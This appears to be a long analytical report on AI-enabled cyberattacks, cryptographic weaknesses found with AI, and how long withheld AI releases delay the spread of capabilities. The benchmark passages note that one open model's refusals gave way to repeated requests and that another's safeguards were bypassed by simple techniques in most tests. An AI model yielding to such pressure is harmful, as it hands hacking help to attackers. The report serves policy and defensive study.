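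Japan's figures rose more steeply. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reported that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number is unknown. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted important infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

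The British finding is the most useful for judging preparation. If ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all these attacks, the victims lacked protections that security agencies had recommended long before Mythos and that required neither a secret model nor a list of newly discovered flaws. The spring's meetings and letters had evidently not reached them, or not persuaded them to act in time. The ECB's deadline for plans fell roughly two months after the rise in attacks began.

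But a rise in attacks does not prove that preparation failed. In a hypothetical example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and 10% succeed. If better defences halve the success rate while cheap AI raises the number of attempts to 5,000, successful attacks rise from 100 to 250 a month, but without the better defences there would have been 500. The Japanese figures cannot separate the two effects because they count reported breaches, not attempts, and an organisation that repels an attack may have nothing to report.

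The attacks also provide little evidence of whether restricting Mythos Preview worked. The NCSC described criminals using familiar methods, with cheap open models and resold access to commercial ones. Withholding one company's best model could not have prevented these attacks, though it may have prevented worse ones that nobody can count.

### A weakness in the mathematics

The hacking warnings concerned mistakes in particular programs, which programmers can correct. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December are in the mathematics behind some of today's cryptography, so they have always existed, and patching a single program will not remove them.

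*Cryptography* scrambles information so that only the intended recipient can read it, and lets a computer prove its identity. Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that it protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks, and can help secure a city's electrical grid. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser and the bank use *public-key cryptography* to agree on a secret key, even if someone is intercepting their messages.

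These methods rely on calculations that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes seconds, but someone given only 3,233 has to search for the two numbers. RSA, one of the most common methods, uses products that can be more than 600 digits long, and no ordinary computer can find the two original numbers by any publicly known method. A large *quantum computer* could find them. Such computers use the physics of very small particles to calculate. Nobody is known to have built one big enough, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has prepared by publishing *post-quantum* standards based on different mathematical problems.

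The weaknesses that the two companies found with AI are a second reason to switch to the new standards, which, according to Anthropic, do not share them. The companies did not name the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and had been briefed, advising people to assume they should replace "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Both are common families of cryptographic methods. His advice does not mean that anyone can now read all traffic protected by these methods. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version used in online finance.

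The announcement was easy to confuse with another from the same week. On 30 November Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Early coverage, including *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), linked this research to the government's warning. Three days later the companies said that the two were unrelated. Within a week, organisations had heard that they should hurry to adopt the new standards and that part of the mathematics behind them was a little less certain. The advice to switch still holds, since a small long-term doubt is better than a known weakness, but it would be unwise to make the new methods hard to replace.

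### Why the switch takes years

Changing the method on one website can be quick. The difficulty is that a large organisation uses cryptography in thousands of places and often has no list of them. It has to go through several stages:

1. Find every program, device and connection that uses an old method, including those inside products bought from others.
2. Ask each supplier when it will support the new method, and wait for those that do not.
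3. Change both ends of each connection, since a bank cannot use a new method with a partner whose computers do not understand it.
4. Replace the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity.
5. Test the result, then turn off the old method so that an attacker cannot force a connection back to it.
6. Replace or isolate equipment that nobody can update.

The last stage may be the slowest, because buyers expect to use industrial controllers and cash machines for many years, and the makers may have left no way to change the cryptography.

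Delay can expose data even if nobody can break the old encryption yet. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, said in an advisory that Tsai quotes that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for 20 years, and attackers become able to break its old encryption in 2040. They could then read any copied record that the hospital sent after 2020 before its 20 years were up. Switching to new encryption in 2030 would protect records sent from then on, but not those copied during the previous ten years. A stolen password is a smaller problem, because its owner can change it long before 2040.

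This explains how officials could call for immediate action while saying there was no immediate danger. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) took the same position. They saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but told businesses to move quickly.

### What the NSA urged on 2 December

The NSA addressed its advisory to the owners, operators and suppliers of *national security systems*, the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. It told them to "immediately accelerate" the switch. They were to list the public-key methods they use, modernise the systems that issue certificates, decide what to do with equipment they cannot patch, and move to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the accompanying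 guidance also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used on websites.

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office told the wider public that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies supported the call to move as soon as possible. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, urged organisations with sensitive data or complex systems to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

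Much of this work began before the AI discoveries became public. The NSA had already required any new system bought for national security use from 1 January 2027 to have quantum-resistant cryptography. An executive order earlier in 2026 moved the federal deadline for completing the switch forward from 2035 to 2030, and Google had set itself a target of 2029. The threat from quantum computing was enough to justify all of these dates, and the companies have not said whether the government knew of the AI findings when it moved the federal deadline.

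| Organisation | Target for its own switch |
|---|---|
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, previously several years later |

The best evidence that the discovery itself changed anyone's plans comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that made it. Both say they are bringing their own switch forward by years and will finish their most important systems first. They know exactly what the weaknesses are, so the new date suggests that they take those weaknesses seriously. But they are young companies with money and skilled engineers, and an old bank with thousands of suppliers could not match their timetable.

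There seems to be no public count of how many banks have switched, or even finished the first stage. The ECB's July letter may have helped indirectly, because a bank that has mapped its systems to patch them faster has also done some of the work of finding its cryptography. But the two tasks compete for the same specialists. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a company that sells tools for managing certificates, told Otto that the challenge would be greatest for infrastructure operators and others short of money and staff.

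### Should the companies have named the methods?

Ordinary coordinated disclosure works because one company can fix the flaw. Here millions of organisations have to act, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not tell all of them without telling attackers too. The two companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

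Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, criticised the result in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) the day before the companies' joint announcement. He pointed out that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had published a single statement with no technical details and no link from its home page. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understood it, the experts who knew more had promised to keep it secret, so everyone else had little information to work with.

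Secrecy makes it harder to decide what to do first. A bank with 500 systems to change would want to start with those that rely on the weakest cryptographic method, but at present it has to guess which those are. It may also struggle to justify the expense to its board when nobody will say what is wrong.

On the other hand, the main remedy is the same whichever old method is affected, and most defenders would still need years to apply it, while publishing the details would help an attacker immediately. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend here than for a flaw that users could repair in a week. It becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because someone else may find the same weaknesses. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not alone in doing such research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop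 adversaries from making similar discoveries.

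## How long does one developer's delay last once others release?

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for 264 days, from 14 February to 5 November 2019. Two Brown University students published their replica on 22 August, 189 days after the announcement. Toner's adaptation buffer therefore lasted about 189 days, because anyone could download the replica during the remaining 75.

The same subtraction works for the later cases, but it is harder to decide which rival's release ended the buffer. The Brown model was a deliberate copy of the withheld system, while most rivals are better than the system being withheld at some things and worse at others. Few outsiders can use the withheld system to compare them.

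### Voice cloning before Voice Engine

A student project published in 2019 could imitate a speaker from five seconds of audio, though not very convincingly. In January 2023 the start-up ElevenLabs opened a much better tool to the public, and within days pranksters were using it to fake clips of celebrities reading out abuse. That September the company Coqui released XTTS, a model anyone could download to copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

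When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine on 29 March 2024, ElevenLabs' tool had been available for fourteen months, and someone had already used it to make the fake Biden call. Withholding Voice Engine therefore gave society no extra time to prepare for voice cloning. Voice Engine may have been more convincing than its rivals, in which case OpenAI withheld only the extra realism. A small gain in realism might help someone get past a bank's liveness check, but criminals were already fooling grandparents with existing tools.

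Microsoft and Meta also withheld voice-cloning models. In January 2023, Microsoft described VALL-E, which needed only three seconds of speech to clone a voice, but did not publish the model. Meta did the same with Voicebox that June, citing the risk of misuse. Three of the world's best-funded AI developers withheld voice cloning, but the public had it anyway because a small start-up released it.

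### Three video generators in six weeks

No video generator on sale in February 2024 came close to Sora's demonstration clips, but by the end of July Sora had three plausible rivals. Luma opened Dream Machine to everyone on 12 June, and Runway released Gen-3 Alpha to paying customers on 1 July. Kuaishou introduced Kling in China in early June and opened it to the rest of the world on 24 July.

Digital Trends judged that Kling matched Sora's quality in its report on the artists' leak that November, *OpenAI's Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of 'art washing'* (2024). Márquez (2024), in *OpenAI Is in Trouble Again as Initial Excitement Wanes for Sora*, noted that the delay had let people explore alternatives such as Gen-3 Alpha. Both were comparing working products with a system that few people had been able to use, and whose February version was too slow to sell. It would be fairer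 to compare the rivals with whatever OpenAI could have released that summer, which might have been no better than Kling. The rivals were also limited. Dream Machine's first clips lasted about five seconds, which is too short for most films but long enough to fake footage of an explosion.

### Mythos Preview and its closed rivals

Anthropic's delay lasted 63 days if Fable 5 counts as the release. But Fable 5 has safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using its hacking skills, so the delay has not ended for the ability that worried Anthropic.

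OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested both models' hacking abilities. On the hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Today. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

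However, AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. It later received the stronger version that Glasswing partners were using, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results on two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", an attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

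Epoch AI estimated the lead by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and drawing a trend line through the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A company on the trend line would therefore have matched Mythos Preview around November 2026, and a company three months ahead of it would have done so around August.

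OpenAI was slightly faster than that, at least on some tests. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, and it did better than Mythos Preview on *ExploitBench*, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's strongest security features to approved customers.

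### The AI Security Institute's open-weight study

For misuse, the most important date is when an open-weight model catches up, because nobody can ban its users. The measured gap between frontier and open-weight models is longer than Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, suggested when he told SC Media, "What's frontier this month is open-weight in a few weeks."

The fullest measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, exploiting them and breaking into websites. It rated 18 as suitable for someone technical but new to security, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for someone with up to ten years', and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts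 at each task. AISI also ran both models on The Last Ones, a 32-step test that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| The Last Ones | As far as Opus 4.5, released nearly 7 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
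| Cost of one run on The Last Ones (about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the simulated network as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but repeating the request a few times overcame this.

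CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's American counterpart, also put the model's hacking skill level with that of Opus 4.6.

AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If open-weight developers could copy the jump with their usual delay of four to seven months, they would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If other developers instead had to progress at the old pace, closed models on Epoch AI's trend would match it in November 2026 and open ones between March and June 2027.

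### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next open-weight model seemed to support the later dates. In July AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine, in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models.

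Three weeks after that assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. At the end of September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) accepted that their company's head start was over, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got round its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

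Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in making open-weight releases look dangerous. The result on Epoch AI's independent index is less dramatic, with GLM-5.3 scoring where closed models stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

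These findings can all be right. GLM-5.3 can do the kind of thing that made Mythos Preview alarming, but probably less often and less reliably. The earliest reasonable date for an open-weight match is therefore the end of August, when Z.ai published the parameters. Under a stricter definition of a match, the date would be later.

| Withheld system and its delay | Rival, and when the public could get it | Days after the announcement | How comparable | Source |
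|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 264 days | Brown replica, 22 August 2019 | 189 | Same size, similar scores | Gokaslan and colleagues |
| Voice Engine: 981 days by 5 December 2026, and continuing | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | None; 14 months before | Good enough to imitate a president by phone | GZERO Media |
| Sora: 298 days | Luma Dream Machine, 12 June 2024 | 118 | Much shorter clips | TechCrunch |
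| Sora | Runway Gen-3 Alpha, 1 July 2024 | 137 | Close enough that people switched | Márquez |
| Sora | Kling outside China, 24 July 2024 | 160 | Similar quality | Digital Trends |
| Mythos Preview: 63 days to Fable 5; hacking ability still restricted | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | At most 23 | Weaker at complete attacks; closed | AISI |
| Mythos Preview | GPT-5.6, July 2026 | 85 to 115 | Ahead on ExploitBench; closed | SC Media |
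| Mythos Preview | Kimi K3, late July 2026 | About 111 | Much weaker; open-weight | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 | About 143 | Same kind of ability, probably less reliable; open-weight | Fasano and colleagues |

Anthropic forecast in June that many other developers would catch up within 6 to 12 months, but by its own account the first open-weight developer did so in under three. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many developers rather than one, but a defender who had planned around it would have had less time to prepare than expected.

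The closed models have since moved further ahead. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Each such advance starts another buffer for a more dangerous ability.

### Why abilities spread

Much of the spread needs no copying, because several laboratories are improving their models in similar ways and reach similar abilities. Z.ai, for example, didn't need anything from Anthropic to improve its model's hacking ability. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability grew faster than it expected while it expanded *post-training*, the practice a model gets after its first training on text. That account somewhat understates the company's intent, because according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026),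 Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

GLM-5.3 also uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. All the gains came from two months of further training on a model that anyone could already download. This is the kind of sudden improvement Toner had worried about.

The second cause is cost. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro, about 45 times less, on tasks that both models always solved. Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, tested GLM-5.2 on one common type of website flaw. The model slightly outscored Anthropic's coding tool and cost about 17 cents per flaw found. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, told SC Media that running a cheap model 10 times can beat running an expensive one once.

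The arithmetic partly supports him. A model that succeeds in 15% of attempts has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. But a model that cannot do a necessary step will fail every time, which is roughly what happened to Kimi K3 on arbitrary code execution. Semgrep also found that a good *harness*, the ordinary software that points a model at the right parts of a program, mattered more than the choice of model. Anyone can write a harness, so users can shorten the buffer without the developer's help.

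A developer can also catch up by *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Withholding the stronger model helps prevent this, because nobody can collect answers from a model they cannot use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that the poor hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. This is plausible, since a model with safeguards refuses many requests for attacks and so gives an imitator little to learn from, but it is still a guess about one company.

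A White House memorandum of 23 April claimed that distilled models do not reproduce the full performance of the originals. The next day Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, and gave the hacking skills of an earlier GLM model as an example. Some evidence suggests that open-weight models are particularly weak at hacking. Epoch AI finds them only about four months behind in general ability, while Barry finds them six to seven months behind in hacking. But their developers may simply have started working on hacking later.

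Leaks are rarer, but they can suddenly end a delay if a model's parameters get out, which did not happen with Sora. In early 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week copies of its parameters were circulating online.

### Rivals who also wait

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It also argued against Anthropic's approach. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai wanted open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few companies controlling them.

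*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai's two-week delay was useful for testing safeguards, but Anthropic found that one serious bug takes about two weeks to patch, so an overworked maintainer had time for perhaps one repair.

Moonshot tried withholding a feature instead of a model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's own figures for a test on real software flaws:

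| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed less than a fifth of the improvement over Kimi K3. They kept Moonshot from setting a new record for open models, which was its stated aim, but a determined attacker could download V4.1-Flash instead.

One company's restraint has limited value because the first release by any company ends society's time to prepare. Suppose five companies can each build a comparable system, and each has a 10% chance of releasing it in any month. The average wait for the first release is about 2.4 months. If two of the five hold back, the wait rises to 3.7 months, and if four do, it rises to ten. Most of the benefit comes from the last companies to hold back, but they also have the strongest commercial reason to release.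 They would have the market to themselves, which was roughly ElevenLabs' position in 2023.

The numbers are invented, and real companies do not decide independently. A company may feel less pressure to hurry if it expects its rivals to wait, and may follow within days if one of them releases. An agreement to wait is therefore more valuable than it appears in the calculation, but also easier to break.

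### Passing a test and carrying out an attack

All the dates for Mythos Preview's rivals depend on tests, and a model can match another on a test long before it is equally useful to a criminal. GLM-5.3's best-known score was 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5, on CyberGym, which gives a model a description of an old flaw in a program and asks it to make the program crash. A criminal would have to do much more than that to rob the program's owner. Epoch AI also suspects that the leading models are already close to the highest score the test allows, so it no longer distinguishes them well.

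The simulated networks are more realistic, but The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models less to knowledge of hacking than to the ability to keep a long operation going and recover from setbacks. An attack on a real company requires a lot of both.

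Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, at first thought this gap made the fears look exaggerated. Over a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview openly in April. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

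Lambert described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. The attack worked, but a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the page. Because of steps like that, real harm can come weeks or months after a model shows the capability on benchmarks. This lag gave defenders extra time after August, though nobody could have predicted how much.

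## Can holding a system back slow preparation down?

In March 2025, after withholding Voice Engine for almost a year, OpenAI explained in *How we think about safety and alignment* why it now believed that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If it is right, holding a system back to give people time may deprive them of the experience they need to prepare. Critics of delay add that outsiders cannot build defences against a system they cannot study, that people stop listening after repeated warnings, and that giving access only to selected users helps the firms that need it least.

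### Learning by using

OpenAI had set out its theory of iterative deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that releasing steadily stronger systems gives "people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". They could try each system, learn its benefits and drawbacks, and write rules while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made "planning in a vacuum very difficult". This is reasonable, since a university that heard in 2019 that machines would soon write fluent prose could not have known which of its courses would be disrupted.

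By 2025 OpenAI was applying the theory to its own past. It had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump, which people could prepare for only by rehearsing. OpenAI wrote in a post that this was why it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". (TheZvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version with the harsher word "disproportionate".) It now expected gradual progress, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

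Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected this history. He said that GPT-2 had deserved caution at the time and that releasing it in steps was fully consistent with iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also complained that the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing a model unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage has the stronger argument about GPT-2, since OpenAI published four versions in nine months and studied each before releasing the next. The main disagreement is about how large the steps should be and who has to prove what before each one.

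OpenAI's theory has always allowed exceptions. The company said in its 2023 essay that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and in its 2025 post that it might limit some future models to trusted users. Neither document explained how to recognise an exception, so the theory cannot explain why OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public but withheld voice cloning. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* noted that learning from released products also suits OpenAI commercially.

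OpenAI offered new evidence for the theory in July 2026. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught while a few staff were using it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored access for some staff. It concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode shows that use reveals things that tests miss, but the users all worked inside OpenAI, so it supports a limited preview at least as well as a public release. A month later, the company paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

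### Universities after ChatGPT

Education is a good test of the theory because OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once, and schools and universities had to adapt while their students were already using it. Six months after the launch, fewer than 10% of schools and universities followed formal guidance on such tools, according to UNESCO (UN News, *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms*).

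The best figures over time come from Britain. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, reported a poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates, taken in December 2025, and compared it with two earlier ones:

| Share of UK undergraduates reporting | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| That they use AI for any purpose | 66% | 92% | 95% |
| That they have used it to prepare assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
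| That they have put AI-written text straight into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| That their university provides AI tools | 9% | 23% | 38% |
| That assessment has changed a lot because of AI | Different question | 56% | 65% |

Universities clearly responded to ChatGPT, but there is little sign that they responded to the GPT-2 warning in 2019. This evidence supports OpenAI's view that use prompts institutions to act when an announcement does not. But students began using AI before their universities responded. In 2024, the share of students using AI was 57 percentage points higher than the share whose university provided it, and the gap was the same in 2026. Universities may have good reasons not to provide AI tools, so changes in assessment are a fairer measure of their response. It took three years for about two-thirds of students to notice a large change in assessment.

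Written policies came more slowly. D2L's *AI Is Here. The Question Now Is What You Do With It*, from a company that sells teaching software, reports that 3% of institutions had a formal AI policy in 2023 and 32% had one in 2026. Half of the teaching staff did not believe their institution's policy worked. A 2025 UNESCO survey found a formal policy at only 19% of higher education institutions worldwide, according to Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. Another UNESCO survey found that nearly two-thirds of institutions had guidance or were developing it, but it covered only institutions in UNESCO's own academic networks, according to EdCentral's *UNESCO survey*.

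In American schools, preparation at first grew about as fast as use. The share of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*. Education Week (2025) reported that the share of school districts that had trained teachers on AI rose from 23% to 48% over roughly the same period, which still left about half the districts with no trained teachers two years after ChatGPT's launch. By 2025 more than half of students and of teachers in the main subjects were using AI, and eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) found that training and policy lagged behind.

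Students bore some of the harm from this lateness. In the British survey, 42% said the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. One student who had never used AI to write an assignment described "constant worry" about detection software. Others thought it unfair that classmates who used AI got better marks.

Using a system doesn't always teach people its limits. Stephenson and Armstrong describe an experiment in which medical students diagnosed virtual patients with or without an AI tool, and with or without feedback from their lecturers. Students with both the tool and feedback did best, while those with only the tool scored lowest and were the most confident. An institution full of such users could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had adapted.

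OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that "society finds ways to co-evolve with the technology". Universities are adapting, but several years late. They can tolerate this delay better than most institutions, because a department that sets a bad assignment this year can set a better one next year.

### Grover as its own detector

The argument about study access dates from May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes news articles, and trained several detectors to detect its output. They used 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones for training, then tested the detectors on an even mix of the two. A detector built from Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detector built from an existing model.

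They explained that a generator picking freely from all possible words drifts into nonsense, so its operator usually excludes the least likely ones. People occasionally use very unlikely words, so a long article without any looks suspicious to a reader who knows the cutoff. The model that generated the article is best placed to detect this. The team concluded that if developers kept generators private, "there will be little recourse against adversarial attacks".

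In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers added that the largest version had cost only about $35,000 to train, so a serious propagandist would build a bigger one instead of using his. He also objected to letting researchers query a model without giving them a copy, because he thought this would either fail to stop misuse or hamper the people working on defences.

The paper's results suggest that outsiders could have managed with less than the full model. A detector built from the middle-sized Grover, which had under a quarter as many parameters, identified the largest model's articles with 79.5% accuracy after seeing 5,000 samples, 12 points lower than with the full model. With only 16 to 256 samples, adding articles from a weaker model raised accuracy to about 78%, from near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

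OpenAI's results were stronger evidence against Zellers's claim. RoBERTa, the basis of its 95% detector for GPT-2, cannot write articles, and even its larger version has about a quarter of the full GPT-2's parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* described the finding as "in part contrary to the findings of GROVER". The two percentages can't be used to rank the detectors because they come from different kinds of text, but the results show that a defender may not need the generator. The detector did need samples of the largest model's writing, which OpenAI had published in May.

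Zellers's team also released Grover more cautiously than its argument implied. At first it gave the largest version only to research teams that applied, and it checked every applicant. More than 30 teams got access this way before the public release in September. Zellers called the vetting slow and admitted that his group had made up the rules on its own. The vetting probably did little harm to detection research, since a few dozen teams are enough to produce a detector that everyone else can use.

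Software repair needs even less access, because a maintainer can fix a flaw from a good description of it. Anthropic sent thousands of reports to projects that had never used Claude Mythos Preview. But outsiders could not check how dangerous the model was in April 2026. Nathan Lambert complained about this in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written that week. He argued that with so few partners given access, strong open models near the same level would make the danger easier to assess, and he wondered whether organisations could adapt them to secure their own software. The UK AI Security Institute's tests later supplied some independent evidence, but only because Anthropic gave the institute access.

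### False alarms

Lambert wrote that people had also called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of fear "came and went". Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Angelo (2026) quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, making a similar complaint that people had predicted "extreme things" that "haven't come to fruition". Lehane, whose company had issued the GPT-2 warning, was talking mostly about jobs.

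The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met bank chiefs about the Mythos warning on the day it was issued, which is evidence against the idea that false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who remembered GPT-2 took Mythos less seriously, so the case for warning fatigue rests on remarks like Lambert's and Lehane's.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, shows how an experienced listener can handle the problem. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published on the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He still believed Anthropic, partly because of outside evidence. Greg Kroah-Hartman of Linux had said that AI-written bug reports had suddenly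 gone from a joke to real reports about a month earlier. Daniel Stenberg of curl was spending hours a day on them. Willison also looked up the OpenBSD fix that Anthropic had mentioned and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

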